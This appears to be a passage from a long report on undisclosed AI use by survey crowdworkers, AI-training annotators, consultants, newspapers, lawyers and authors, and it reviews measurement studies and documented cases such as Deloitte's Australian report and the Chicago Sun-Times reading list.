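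The MTurk figure may not describe 41 separate people. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have been running many accounts. None of the Prolific participants had such addresses. The flagged participants also did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% answered correctly, against 91% of the others), although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones carelessly. The flagged group's median time was about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant. These workers may care more about saving effort than saving time, or they may have been doing something else at the same time.

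MTurk also did worst in the other platform comparisons, including the agent tests, which 41% of its respondents failed. Retraction Watch reported that in Gordon's study, which Prolific funded, about 16% of 400 MTurk responses looked as if a person had not written them, a far higher share than at the 12 other companies. Gordon thinks most of these came from older scripted bots, because the responses showed poor comprehension and chatbots did much better on the same questions. The share of MTurk responses that were suspect was therefore 16%, 41% or 84%, depending on what the researchers were looking for.

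Few researchers will need to choose between these figures for a new study. Amazon said in August 2026 that it would close MTurk permanently on 30 September (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*). But data that buyers collected there after 2022 will stay in use, and some of the workers will presumably move to other platforms. MTurk once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it for full-time work, lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among its tasks in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*.

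Four people out of 50 on Prolific is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but a larger study found a similar rate. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) logged the keystrokes of 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. They looked for people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the keystrokes with the final text by hand. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants were more than twice as likely as the rest to share a location with another participant, so some may have had another person answer for them.

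A looser measure gives a much higher number on the same platform. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. They rightly present this only as a sign of possible AI use. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but the full set of rules flagged 23%.

Xu and Malkin also tried to reduce AI use. On Prolific, asking participants to promise not to use AI reduced the number of suspected users from four to zero, and doubling the length of the survey reduced it to one. With 50 people in each group, neither change was significant. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about how drone operators should combine people's data. The page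 recorded no keystrokes for 13.7%, perhaps because they had disabled the blocking script. Since the rules for spotting AI relied mainly on copying and pasting, blocking it also removed the best evidence of who was using AI.

### Donated chat histories

All of these studies infer AI use from the answers, from behaviour on the survey page or from what workers say. Sehgal and colleagues instead examined workers' ChatGPT histories. They started with 767 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier project. In the summer of 2026 they invited them to upload their Prolific records as well, and 425 did. After exclusions, they had 408 workers with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

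They then narrowed these down in two steps:

1. They matched the times in the two records and found 12,564 submissions (1.76%) during which the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message.
2. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the messages and decide whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study wanted from the participant. Explaining the instructions did not count, and neither did translating or editing an answer that the worker had already given.

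The result was 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author coded a random 100 of the matched submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Even many mistakes by the model could not change this percentage much, because these workers sent ChatGPT messages during only 1.76% of their submissions.

This method has a large advantage over keystroke logs because chat histories record help that the logs can miss, such as an answer that a worker retypes or a multiple-choice option that a chatbot picked. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 57% involved free text (some had both). In 55% of the assisted submissions, workers used AI content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference. Workers sent ChatGPT a single message in 40% of the assisted submissions.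 In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time spent on the study, so most of the help was with particular questions.

Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT if the study was longer or better paid, or if they used ChatGPT a lot in general. Those who took more studies per day were not more likely to use it. These Prolific records show no rise in the rate over the three years, although Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had feared one when they called their 2023 result a "canary in the coal mine".

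The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on workers' use of other chatbots. Of the 408 workers, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those chats. If workers had used other services on three times as many submissions as they used ChatGPT on, the total would be about 4% of submissions. That would change how a researcher should think about the risk, but it would still be far below a third. The study also left out people who seldom or never use ChatGPT. They presumably use it less on Prolific too, which would make the study's estimate too high.

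Selection is harder to assess. People who have AI do most of their studies have good reason not to share the evidence. The invitation did not mention the earlier chat donation, and among the 767, those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. This gives some reassurance about the second donation, but not about the people who never donated their chats. It is also impossible to check whether workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them. The result applies to only one platform, which by most accounts is among the best.

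### From 68% of workers to 1% of submissions

In the same records, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they used it on only 1% of submissions. Both figures are possible because each worker made many submissions. The 408 workers made 712,930 in total, or about 1,750 each, and had ChatGPT's help with 7,100 of them, or about 17 each.

Over that many submissions, even very rare use makes most people into users. If a worker has a probability *p* of using AI on each submission, independently of the others, the chance that they have used it at least once after *n* submissions is

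1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A worker who uses AI on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. At one in a hundred, the chance is practically 100%. So if all 408 workers had used ChatGPT at the average rate of 1%, we would expect every one of them to have used it at some point. About 129 never did, so others must have used it more than the average.

The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64.1% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, about 217 each. The other 258 or so workers who had ever used ChatGPT averaged about ten each, over a period of up to three years. Without the top 21, the overall rate of assisted submissions falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. The published percentages imply that even the top 21 used ChatGPT on only 5% or 6% of their submissions.

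The chat records also show that workers' own reports of using AI on studies are unreliable. About 63% of the workers in the 2026 survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those workers had used it on a study, the same share as in the donated histories, then at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had done so. Only 11% to 14% reported it. The donors had long records on Prolific, and therefore more opportunities to use it, which may explain some of the difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

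The arithmetic does not explain why other researchers found AI use in 9% or 33% of the answers to a single Prolific study. Those are submission-level figures too, since each person took part once. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. An average over 127,000 studies includes many short questionnaires that are quicker to answer than to paste into a chatbot, and a few long writing tasks where AI use may be common. A study that asks for a page of text is likely to have a rate closer to the summarising experiment's than to 1%. The 2023 estimates also came from a classifier, which may have exaggerated them somewhat, but they agree with the copying records, so false positives are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

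### Payment for assisted work

Workers who used ChatGPT were almost always paid. Researchers approved 99.6% of submissions made with ChatGPT and 99.7% of the others, counting only submissions they had approved or rejected. The difference was not statistically significant. The approval rate was about the same for free text (99.5%) as for multiple choice and other fixed answers (99.7%).

Sehgal and colleagues usually could not see a study's rules on AI, but sometimes a worker had pasted the instructions, including a ban on AI, into ChatGPT. The model flagged 73 assisted submissions as breaking an explicit ban, and Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 by hand. One worker withdrew their submission, and the researchers running the studies approved and paid for the other 60. These are only the cases in which the ban appeared in the chat, so we can't infer from them how often workers break such rules.

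Approval doesn't prove that a researcher was fooled. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI, and Veselovsky and colleagues promised to pay workers who admitted it. Xu and Malkin also note that Prolific has complicated rules about when researchers may reject a response, and requires them to report suspected AI use through its support service. A researcher who doubts a one-dollar answer may well pay for it and leave it out of the analysis. Nobody can tell from the payment records how often this happens. Either way, the worker is paid and gets an approved submission on their record.

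## AI use among the contractors who train AI models

Sehgal and colleagues could measure AI use because workers gave them both their chat histories and their Prolific records. The evidence about annotators who work for AI developers comes from leaked documents and interviews with a handful of workers, most of them anonymous. It shows that some annotators use AI against the rules and that vendors dismiss people for it, but it doesn't include a measurement of what share of workers use AI or what share of submissions involve it.

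### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

For his second article, Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their work for using AI. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. "Tons" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and it doesn't include anyone who used AI without being caught.

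The reviewers are contractors too. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, and tasks finished very quickly. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors are unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the worker, because the worker could then hide the signs better. This precaution is sensible, but it means an innocent worker has no specific evidence to respond to.

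Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether an AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer was usually yes. This is weak evidence of how common AI use is, since people post examples that already look suspicious, and the colleagues who answer are guessing too.

Mercor told Cox, without giving figures, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes experts from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI for a task. The company may have better evidence than the reviewers do, because some of its contractors must install monitoring software before they start, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine.

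One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said, adding that the job gave them no joy and no sense of contributing to society. Another person, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either picked replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A ban on AI does not prevent this, and the resulting labels are probably worse than a chatbot's.

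New Scientist found the same practice in the summer of 2026. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarises its investigation as showing that many of the people who train the most advanced models break company rules by using chatbots for their tasks. Passages reposted by the forum user Infrapink and others, apparently from the same article, describe two of these workers under false names. "Alice" felt no guilt and thought that only careless users got caught. "Bob" secretly used AI while training models through Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals. Bob also said that management wavered between mild tolerance of AI and an outright ban, so some workers may not have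 known which rule applied to them.

### Scale AI's work for Google

Vendors were already struggling with AI-generated work in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which trained Google's AI systems, was supposed to be staffed by specialists in the relevant fields. Sam Blum investigated it for the magazine Inc. in June 2025, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore recounts the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents cover March 2023 to April 2024 and describe a flood of "spam", defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, the kind of AI-text detector that the OpenAI document now forbids.

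Many of the problems began with hiring. A former manager who approved work at Remotasks told Inc. that customers asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked the degrees. The manager also recalled the day Scale assigned "800 spammers" to one team, who spammed every task. Many spammers were paid, and some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* describes a different failure, which the news organisation Africa Uncensored uncovered in August 2025. Thousands of people with strong credentials had signed up as "AI tutors" but sat idle while low-paid workers did the tasks.

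A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale may have paid for a lot of spam and then discarded most of it. The former contractors said it was almost impossible to catch everyone. Even with a full count of the spam, we would not know how much came from AI, because the definition of spam also covers gibberish and factual errors.

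Scale also banned people who had not broken its rules. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices* reports that Business Insider found lists of suspected cheaters in Google files that Scale had left publicly accessible, along with a list of nearly 1,000 contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake. "Cheating" in these lists may not mean AI use, and the error rate is unknown without the total number of bans. But with so many known mistakes, a vendor's ban count is not a reliable measure of how many contractors cheated.

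### Accounts for sale

Some of Scale's attempts to stop spam were crude. Memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule gives honest workers in those countries a reason to use someone else's account. So does pay, because Outlier bases its rates on what is customary in the worker's country.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents the market that has grown out of these differences. In Facebook groups, people buy and sell identity-verified accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other platforms. Some account holders in Europe and North America keep their accounts and hire a "tasker", often in Kenya, to do the work for a share of the pay. The reporters posed as an account holder and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them, and one said that the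 owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. One seller advertised an account that pays $35 an hour. At that rate, a tasker on 40% would earn $14 an hour and the account holder would get $21.

An identity check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later. The vendor's records may therefore have the wrong name, country and qualifications for the worker, and a worker whose account is banned can look for another. One man who said he managed a team of taskers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and asked the reporters whether they had any more.

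Selling an account is a separate issue from using AI. A tasker in Nairobi who specialises in maths problems had been working through an Italian account, and he may well be better at maths than its owner. If the developer only wants correct solutions, it may lose nothing. If it wants to know which replies Italians prefer, it gets a Kenyan's preference recorded as an Italian's, and if the tasker also asks a chatbot, the answer doesn't reflect any person's preference.

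The size of this market is hard to judge. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and one participant claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. But sellers have reason to exaggerate, and some never deliver an account. One took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50, and never handed over the account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun banning many more people.

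### Pay, deadlines and unstable projects

Using a chatbot saves time, which many annotators are short of. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed US data workers, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for time when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $11.76 an hour once the waiting is counted. Many tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given estimates said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

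A union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, but other accounts are similar. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli (2025) quotes a Guardian article about a woman who rates Google's AI products and felt pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers in five countries said they were mostly not paid for training and meetings. One of them, a language specialist in Portugal, earned roughly the minimum wage before counting those hours. According to Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, a summary of a Business Insider report, Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts and less work after Meta invested in Scale.

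Experts can also earn much less than the advertised rate. In Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a worker describes a job advertised at $50 an hour. Half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task take equal time, the average is $37.50 an hour. The worker also earned nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly, even after an hour of trying to find a harder one. The risk of unpaid work gives workers a strong reason to ask a second chatbot for ideas.

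Projects can also end without warning. Katya, a worker in the feature that 凤凰网 translated, joined Mercor after AI had automated much of the work in her field, content marketing. She was writing example questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, and each task took hours. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage from the feature, in which a worker asks how long some new tasks will last because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not".

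An annotator whose project could end overnight earns more by finishing as many tasks as possible before then. The threat of removal is also weaker when the project may end in a few days anyway. Bianet describes the same insecurity among the highest-paid experts.

None of this shows how much AI use these conditions cause. The union's figures and most of the interviews are about working conditions, and we have no comparison of AI use on good and bad projects. Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because Sehgal and colleagues found more ChatGPT use in better-paid studies. The dismissed contractor who spoke to Cox complained about joyless work, which higher pay would not necessarily fix.

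### How far the crowdworker figures apply

Annotation for AI developers often involves much more writing than most Prolific studies do, so the 1% of submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found is probably too low an estimate for annotators. Katya's tasks, for example, took hours. The summarising experiments are a closer match. In those, AI use was about a third without a ban and a sixth with both a ban and a technical obstacle. Annotators also spend their working days with chatbots, and frequent chatbot users were the most likely to use one in those experiments.

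Other differences suggest a lower rate. Other contractors read the annotators' work, monitoring software tracks some of them, and an expert who earns $100 an hour has more to lose than someone who risks having a one-dollar answer rejected by a researcher. Some tasks are also hard to hand over to AI, because the vendor pays only for questions that a good model gets wrong. For text-heavy annotation, any figure between 1% and a third is plausible. AI use in rating tasks is even harder to estimate. Contractors following a guide that Cox quotes judge whether a reply is "appropriately warm", and a score for warmth doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose it.

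The percentage of submissions written with AI can also be misleading when tasks differ greatly in length. Suppose an annotator has ten rubrics to write, each of which should take ten hours, and 990 pairs of replies to compare at three minutes each. If a chatbot writes five of the rubrics and the annotator does everything else, only 0.5% of the submissions are AI-written. But those five rubrics should have taken 50 of the roughly 150 hours, so a chatbot did a third of the work. The developer may also use each rubric to grade thousands of replies.

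### What vendors and developers could publish

Disclosure is easy where AI use is allowed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper about reward models, states that annotators could consult a search engine or leading AI models, and names the models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For comparisons with an objective answer, a model judged in advance whether each reply was correct, so annotators no longer had to ask one themselves. Users of the resulting reward models can see that the human labels are not independent of those AI models. To know how much the annotators contributed, a reader would also need to know how often they disagreed with the AI's judgement.

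Forbidden use is harder to measure, but a vendor could do it with a random audit. Its reviewers would check tasks chosen at random, including ones that look perfectly normal. Among these, the vendor would plant some tasks that it knows an AI did and others that people did under supervision. Suppose the reviewers flag a share *q* of the ordinary tasks, a share *s* of the planted AI tasks and a share *f* of the planted human tasks. Then

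true share = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This is the correction used earlier for the open-ended survey answers, but it doesn't assume that the detector catches every AI answer. Reviewers might flag 8% of ordinary tasks and 3% of planted human ones. The estimated share of ordinary tasks done with AI would then be 8.8% if they catch 60% of the planted AI tasks, and 18.5% if they catch 30%. The planted AI tasks would have to resemble what workers submit, including AI text that someone has edited, or the reviewers would seem to catch more AI work than they do.

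A useful disclosure would give these results separately for written answers, rubrics and ratings, along with:

- how many workers and tasks the audit covered, and what the rule on AI was;
- how many people the vendor removed for using AI, how many appealed, and how many it reinstated;
- whether it deleted the work of the people it removed, or had already delivered it.

Because OpenAI both buys the contractors' work and runs ChatGPT, it could also compare the times of their tasks with their ChatGPT histories, with their consent, as Sehgal and colleagues did for Prolific. This check would miss any use of other companies' chatbots, and contractors who had broken the rules would have good reason to refuse consent.

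A vendor that published a rate of 5% would probably look worse than a competitor that published nothing. Developers could avoid this by asking all their vendors for the same figures.

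## Ghostwriters, freelancers, consultants and lawyers

Outsiders read commissioned reports, articles and legal briefs, unlike a contractor's ratings, which stay in a developer's database. Some of these readers know the subject better than the client does. Outside readers exposed three of the best-documented cases of AI text in commissioned work, all from 2025. In each case, the text had passed through several people, almost all of whom had relied on someone earlier to check it.

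### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* gives the price as A$440,000. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system worked as intended. It agreed to one use of AI, analysing the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that the department licensed and hosted.

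Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources, according to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance later released. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

The client also looked at the references. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems three days before the firm delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. This kind of check could not catch the invented books and articles, because Deloitte had cited them without links.

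Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, and on 22 August a journalist asked the department about them. Deloitte had credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote, and had quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Department staff then checked the references one by one. They could not find some of the sources. Others were real, but the references gave a wrong date, committee or author's name, which are mistakes a person could easily make.

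Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that AI had caused errors in the citations, and that it had already explained this to its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The client disputed this in a letter of 8 September, writing that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. By then, Deloitte had acknowledged that its staff broke the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. The client demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price.

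In October 2025, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that staff had not followed proper review and oversight processes. The firm maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may well be true if AI did only the jobs Deloitte described, but the department has to rely on Deloitte's account of how it used AI. The original report didn't mention even the AI use that the department had approved. Deloitte added that to the methodology in September, and the department published another corrected version in February 2026.

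### The Chicago Sun-Times's summer reading list

In February 2025, the freelancer Marco Buscaglia put together a summer guide called "Heat Index" for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics and columns to newspapers. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check its answers. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that King apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. Buscaglia had a day job and freelanced late at night, and told Beres and Warzel he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

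King sold the guide to a handful of newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) confirms that the paper printed it on 15 May and that its newsroom did not edit it. The Chicago Sun-Times printed it on 18 May. Its circulation department had bought the guide to save money, and a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed it. Staff had wrongly assumed that the supplier had an editorial process. Both newspapers put their own logo on the cover, so readers had reason to think that the newsroom endorsed the guide.

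Ten of the fifteen recommended books did not exist. CBS News noted that the other five were real but old, including one from 1954. Other articles in the guide quoted a supposed Cornell food anthropologist whom the university had never employed and a supposed national park official who had never worked for the park service. On 19 May, four days after the Inquirer printed the guide, a book blogger posted a photo of the list and pointed out the fake titles.

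King and the Inquirer both had policies against AI-generated content. King said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, and stopped working with him. At least in this case, King's policy depended on freelancers to disclose their own AI use. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the Sun-Times's owner had only a draft policy. The owner's chief executive listed her own quick approval of the deal as one of five human mistakes behind the episode. The direct cost to the paper was small. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reports that it did not charge subscribers for that day's edition.

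### An outline passed between two law firms

US federal rules hold lawyers to a stricter standard than newspapers set for their suppliers. A lawyer who files a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows that this certification can provide little assurance when two firms share the work.

Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who copied its legal research into the brief. They did not know that Copeland had used AI and did not ask, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to oversee the exchange of evidence, described these events in an order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

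Wilner checked the citations because he found the arguments interesting and wanted to read the cases. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. He emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not confirm. K&L Gates thanked him and sent a new version without those two the same day, but it still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The lawyers admitted using AI only after he ordered them to explain themselves.

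Wilner threw out the briefs and denied the lawyers' request for evidence, even though their client had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own work on the matter and $5,000 towards the other side's fees. He did not punish any lawyer individually. He wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material in a judicial order. Other lawyers could then have cited the order, and readers would have had a judge's word that the material was real.

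The accountability view relies on lawyers to answer for what they sign. These lawyers did answer for their brief, but knowing they might have to didn't make them check it beforehand. Even when Wilner queried them directly, they fixed only the two errors he had named. A similar case followed in June 2026, when lawyers for an anti-pornography group filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it, according to Masnick on Techdirt.

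### How AI text comes to light

Invented sources revealed the use of AI in all three cases and in several others. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies attributed to real researchers in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) describes another consultancy's report that was full of invented material. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, June 2026) lists five cases that embarrassed governments.

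Readers can expose an invented book by searching for it, but they have no check that simple when a consultant has an AI write the analysis and then attaches real references. The known cases are therefore mostly evidence about careless users. They may also be unrepresentative of what people use AI for. By Deloitte's account, its staff were caught using AI to tidy footnotes, while another firm could have an AI draft a whole chapter without anyone noticing.

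In 2026, the Quebec publisher Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after examining the metadata of some documents (the information a file stores about its own history). It concluded that he had used AI while writing his debut (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*). This method works only if the publisher can get the working files. Even then, Boréal conceded that the extent of the AI use was unclear (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, 2026, *KI-Streit um Bestseller*).

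In November, the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a fantasy novel by Ilona Andrews and confirmed that the art involved generative AI, although the author's contract and the art contract both banned it. Two artists had warned about the cover in Instagram comments, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI tools to writers. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art.

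An accusation of AI use can be very hard to settle without an invented source or a revealing file. In July 2026, a literary agency withdrew a debut crime novel because it could no longer substantiate what the author had told it about AI. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a blog post, puts the lost deal at $2.4 million. The novelist says the story and voice are his own and that he has time-stamped drafts to prove it.

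Another agent dropped the novel *Wild Horse Country* in November. In a letter that Schmidt reposted, the agent said the author had categorically denied using AI, had a contract that banned it, and had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. The AI detector Pangram had flagged the text, but two other detectors reportedly had not. The author maintains she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Neither novel is a known case of AI writing.

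### AI text in American newspapers

To estimate how much AI text goes unnoticed, researchers have to examine work that nobody has complained about. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

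They also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Many opinion writers are outsiders, so these pieces are a better parallel to commissioned work. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of the opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of other articles in the same papers. Most of the 219 authors with a flagged piece were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Prominent people often have staff who draft for them, so some of these authors may not know that an AI wrote part of their article.

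Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, and they treat its results as estimates, not proof about any single article. They checked it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. The flagged share rose to 3.4% in 2025, so false positives explain very little of it unless people have begun to write more like chatbots. A more serious limitation is that about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixtures of human and AI writing, and Pangram can't show whether the author had an AI write the argument or just polish some paragraphs.

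Readers seldom learn that a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Reporters may not know that their own articles contain AI text. One article that Pangram classed as human-written included a quotation that looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had sent the reporter text from a chatbot.

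The audit also suggests that fact-checkers would fail to identify many AI-written articles. The researchers checked 100 articles classed as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written for fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and similar errors, and found at least one in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. A fact-checker who caught every such error would still have no reason to suspect the other 59% of the AI-generated articles.

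Errors are also a poor sign that an AI wrote something, because there are so many more human articles. If we apply the two error rates to the whole collection and leave out the mixtures, we get:

| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with errors | Articles with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | about 9,800 | 41% | about 4,000 |
| Human-written | about 169,400 | 5% | about 8,500 |

About two-thirds of the articles with errors would be human-written. With samples of only 100, the true proportion could be quite different. An invented book is much stronger evidence than a wrong date, but most newspaper errors are not that blatant.

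### Why people keep quiet

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people worked with an AI on personalised texts. Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of what the AI had written, but they also did not publicly name the AI as the author. Personalising the texts did not change this effect. People who had more influence over a text felt more strongly that it was theirs.

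The researchers also told some participants that a human ghostwriter had produced the text. These participants were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, so the gap between whom they saw as the owner and whom they named as the author was even larger. They justified the gap in similar ways. Politicians generally aren't expected to credit their speechwriters, and these results suggest that people are applying the same custom to AI. The samples are small, though, and people may behave differently when a contract forbids AI.

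Disclosing the use of AI also lowers trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found this consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, on tasks that ranged from writing messages to analysis and art. Datbot, a vendor's blog that summarises the results, puts the fall in trust at 20% for graphic designers who admitted to AI help and 18% for advertisers. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell because participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

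Newspapers have a similar reason not to disclose their use of AI. The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments in which people believed news less if they thought an AI wrote it.

People who hide their use of AI lose even more trust if someone else reveals it, as Schilke and Reimann found in the last five experiments. Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then a person who cares only about trust does better by staying silent when

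*p* < *d* ÷ *e*

Suppose a designer loses 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and would lose 40% if the client found out some other way (the 40% is only an illustration). Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above one half. That chance is probably far lower for someone who checks the AI's references. The threshold is higher where the client bans AI, because the designer could lose the whole commission by disclosing.

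The novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and that she advises authors not to disclose that they use AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). A freelancer who does disclose it has to compete for work with people who use the same tools without saying so.

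## What hidden AI data does to training

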